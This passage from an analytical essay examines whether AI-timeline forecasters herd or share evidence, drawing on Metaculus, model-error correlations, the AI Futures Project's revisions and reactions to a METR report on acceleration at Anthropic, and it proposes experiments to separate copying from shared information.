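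A rough version needs only averages. Suppose half of a set of events happen. Forecasters give an average of 65% to the events that happen and 35% to those that don't, and individual forecasts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points. The overall average forecast is 50%, which matches the share of events that happen, so there is no bias. The gap between 65% and 35% reflects information, and the scatter is noise.

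| | Average forecasts | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 65% and 35% | 20 points | 0.16 |
| After moving towards the group's average | 65% and 35% | 10 points | 0.13 |
| After finding better evidence instead | 75% and 25% | 20 points | 0.10 |

Accuracy improves in both of the last two rows, so a better score can't show whether forecasters learned something about the world or only removed noise by moving towards the average. Satopää and his co-authors applied the model to forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence agencies, and found that much of the benefit of training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters came from reducing noise.

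For AI forecasts, the most useful test would compare people who can see the crowd's forecast with people who can't. If seeing it reduces scatter without making the forecasts better informed, the group's growing agreement isn't new evidence about AI. The test requires many resolved questions, each with many forecasters, because a single question can't distinguish a lucky guess from good information.

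### Forecasting before seeing the crowd

The most direct way to rule out copying is to collect forecasts before anyone can see the others. On many tournament questions, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a *hidden period* at the start, because it is much better than most individual forecasters and someone could get decent scores by always copying it. Some tournaments also give that period extra weight when calculating how much of a question's lifetime a person covered. If the weight is 50%, anyone who waits for the Community Prediction to appear can get at most 50% coverage.

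Comparing forecasts from just before and just after the reveal shows how far people move towards the crowd. The crowd's median contains real evidence, so moving towards it may be justified. Checking whether it was requires outcomes, or the comparison of information and noise described above.

Hiding the crowd's forecast stops forecasters from copying it, but they may still rely on the same sources. A hundred people who have never seen one another's forecasts may all have based them on the same chart. On a well-known question about AI, many will have seen prominent people's predicted dates on social media and could copy those instead.

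### When forecasters consult the same AI

Forecasters may also converge because they ask similar AI systems for advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical of people. He concludes that three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula used above gives 1.2.

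Some of that correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. When an event with a true probability of 20% happens, three excellent forecasters will all be about 80 points too low. The Metaculus community's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, and the models' scores were between 0.161 and 0.183. If we treat the whole of the community's score as unavoidable luck and take it out of the models' errors, the remaining correlation is

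(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5,

where 0.125 is the average covariance between two models' errors and 0.163 is their average variance. By that measure, three models are worth about 1.5. Asking a second and third model is still much less useful than it looks.

Spiro then checked whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. He used 179 questions open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20), but they were also moving towards the truth. After he allowed for that, people had closed about 2% of the gap between themselves and the models, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also measured the change from before November 2022 to early 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on a chatbot, so it is weak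 evidence about how they work now.

Spiro also found that people had been making similar errors before ChatGPT existed. Across five subjects, the models' average bias correlated with the community's at 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and at −0.28 for later ones. With only five subjects, that change could easily be chance (p = 0.92). If the earlier match is real, it suggests the models learned common human biases from their training data. An AI's agreement with a forecaster would then be weak support for her view, even if neither had influenced the other.

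### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often and explained why, so its forecasts are a good place to look for these effects.

| Published | What changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had gone from 2027 to 2028 since summer 2024 | The gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| December 2025 | A new model put the full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old one | Smaller expected speed-ups from AI before full automation |
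| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of task AI can complete |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland | Data on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers |
| November 2026 | Replacing the best human AI researchers: now likely in 2027 for every author | METR's report on Anthropic |

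The December row compares two models, not the authors' personal medians, and the November row concerns a harder milestone than Automated Coder, but the direction of the changes is still informative. If people update well, others shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. The five revisions moved the forecast later twice and then earlier three times, changing direction once. Five coin tosses would change direction at most once 31% of the time, so this record isn't evidence of predictable drift.

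The reasons the forecasts moved matter more than the direction they moved in. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the dates moved later in December largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it fully automated coding. In November 2026 the dates moved earlier because that speed-up turned out to be larger than expected. The same uncertain quantity drove both changes, and every author's forecast depends on it, so when all the forecasts move together, a change in that one estimate may be the cause.

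The same thing happened on a smaller scale in April. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of how long AI's task length takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Both were responding to METR's new measurements, and they entered their new estimates into the same model. That alone would make their dates move together without either copying the other. Separately, Kokotajlo was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the task length that Automated Coder would require from three years to one.

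The AI Futures Project openly gives weight to other people's opinions. Some AI company researchers expected automation even sooner than the group did, and in April the group counted this as modest evidence. It argued that if nobody at these companies expected Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. The inference is reasonable, but it makes those researchers' opinions part of the group's forecast, so anyone who cites the researchers and the group as two sources is counting some of the evidence twice.

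The August update lets us measure one instance of deference. Its simplest model starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 and thought that Automated Coder would correspond to 20, so the wait is

doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = doubling time × 4.25.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought progress was slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this version of the model gives May 2028. With 3.6 months, it would give November 2027. His deference therefore moved this model's date later by at most six months, which made the forecast less startling. He deferred because he respected their judgment and thought it contained evidence,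 so this wasn't herding in the strict sense.

The group's remaining disagreements also count against strong herding. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070. They work together, share a model and publish on the same page, so they would be unlikely to leave a 40-year gap if they mainly wanted to match each other.

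Published dates can lag behind beliefs for more mundane reasons. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, explains that they kept the scenario in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". A reader who took the title as the team's shared forecast would have overestimated how much its members agreed.

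### Who moved after METR's report

The largest joint movement followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its authors were less certain overall and said they wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

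Five days later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That was at least a year earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast in August, and about three years earlier than Lifland had. Lifland and colleagues say the report was the biggest of many reasons for the change.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, the same calculation would give 1.24. Every forecast that relies on METR's central estimate would then be too early for the same reason, however many people had published one.

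Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks soon afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a possibility rather than a median estimate, and without an earlier forecast in the same form we can't tell how far his view has moved. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married, as an example of how closely connected people in the field are. Friends and colleagues can reach the same conclusion for good reasons, but an outsider shouldn't treat their forecasts as independent.

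Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research is automated. He projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, and said this agreed with other methods. But the AI Futures Project had also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data, so his result repeats one of its calculations and is not a separate check on them.

Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and made only minor changes. Naam still thinks the forecasts are too aggressive. He relies on OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, which is separate from the METR report and measures something different. Disagreement from someone with separate evidence is more informative about whether the dates are right than agreement from another forecaster who has read the METR report.

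### Were they updating late?

Mowshowitz thinks many of these changes were overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), he argues that anyone who made a major update because of the report was probably right to, but must have made a mistake beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was a factor of at least 1.5. In his later post, Mowshowitz asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find.

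A forecast should already include what its author expects to learn, so a big jump is reasonable only if the result was a surprise. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of the milestone arriving in 2027 at 60% after a report of a large speed-up and at 15% after a report of a small one. If she thinks there is a 4% chance of a large speed-up, her forecast beforehand should be 17%, and if she thinks there is a 50% chance, it should be 38%. A report of a large speed-up would then raise her forecast by 43 points in the first case and 22 in the second.

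It did surprise the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4% in August. That forecast came before the Opus 5.5 documentation, and the group published nothing new until November, so its forecasts can't show whether its forecasters changed their views in two stages or all at once. Lifland's summary mentions only one large jump.

Mowshowitz's charge goes too far if it means that nothing in the report was news. METR had seen both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who trusted the public version had good reason to expect less acceleration. People could also reasonably discount what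 a company said about its own progress in the months before it sold shares to the public, and give more weight to the same conclusion when an outside group reached it.

Staff surveys were hard to interpret too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic's measured progress had only doubled. Someone who had seen dramatic survey answers earlier in the year couldn't have inferred the pace of research from them.

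Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He takes this as a sign of how many people had missed the obvious. But these people were well informed and had studied the question closely, so it could equally mean that the public evidence was weaker than he remembers. They may also have shared a mistake, because they and most other forecasters had relied for years on METR's measurements of task length. In August 2025, Greenblatt used that series in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) to argue that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with task length doubling every 135 days instead of the historical 210. Most of the forecasters whom FutureSearch tracks also moved to later dates that year.

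Shared evidence explains most of the November movement better than copying does. The forecasters named a specific source, several showed their calculations, and people who interpreted the source differently, like Mowshowitz, kept different dates. It is much harder to tell whether the evidence was good. METR discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so nearly everyone who moved was trusting METR's reading of data they couldn't see. The November forecasts are closer to one or two independent judgments about the speed-up than to a dozen.

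### Which tests can be run now

Researchers could apply all four tests to short-range AI questions, such as benchmark scores and company revenue a few months ahead, but they could test much less with a single distant milestone.

| Test | On many short-range questions | On one milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Overshooting the consensus | Works once a few hundred forecasts have outcomes | Impossible before arrival, and one outcome afterwards |
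| Belief movement | Works even before the questions resolve | One series per person, and everyone reacts to the same news |
| Bias, information and noise | Works with many forecasters on each question | Can't separate information from luck |
| Forecasts made before seeing others' | Shows copying, and later whether it helped | Shows copying, but not whether it helped |

The test of belief movement on a single milestone remains weak even with many forecasters, because their forecasts can move together. If 300 people all raise their probability for 2030 after one report and lower it after the next, their 300 series are nearly one series repeated.

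Only the last test gives a useful answer about the milestone itself before it arrives. A panel could ask all its members for a date, then show a randomly chosen half the medians of the other members and of a few famous forecasters. A month later, it would ask everyone again. Both halves would see the same news in between, so any extra movement towards the medians in the half that saw them would come from having seen them. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people in each half, and LEAP has more than enough experts. To separate deference from herding, the panel could promise some members of each half, chosen at random, that nobody would ever see their names. Those members should worry less about their reputations, but any evidence in other people's forecasts would be just as useful to them.

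Timing surveys around a major report would also help separate shared information from herding. The day before METR or a similar group publishes one, a panel could collect forecasts, along with each person's probabilities for what the report will find. It could collect forecasts again within hours of publication, before the best-known forecasters have responded, and a third time two weeks later. Changes between the first two rounds would mostly reflect the report, and the earlier probabilities would show how large a change each person's own expectations justified. Changes between the last two rounds would include any influence forecasters had on one another.
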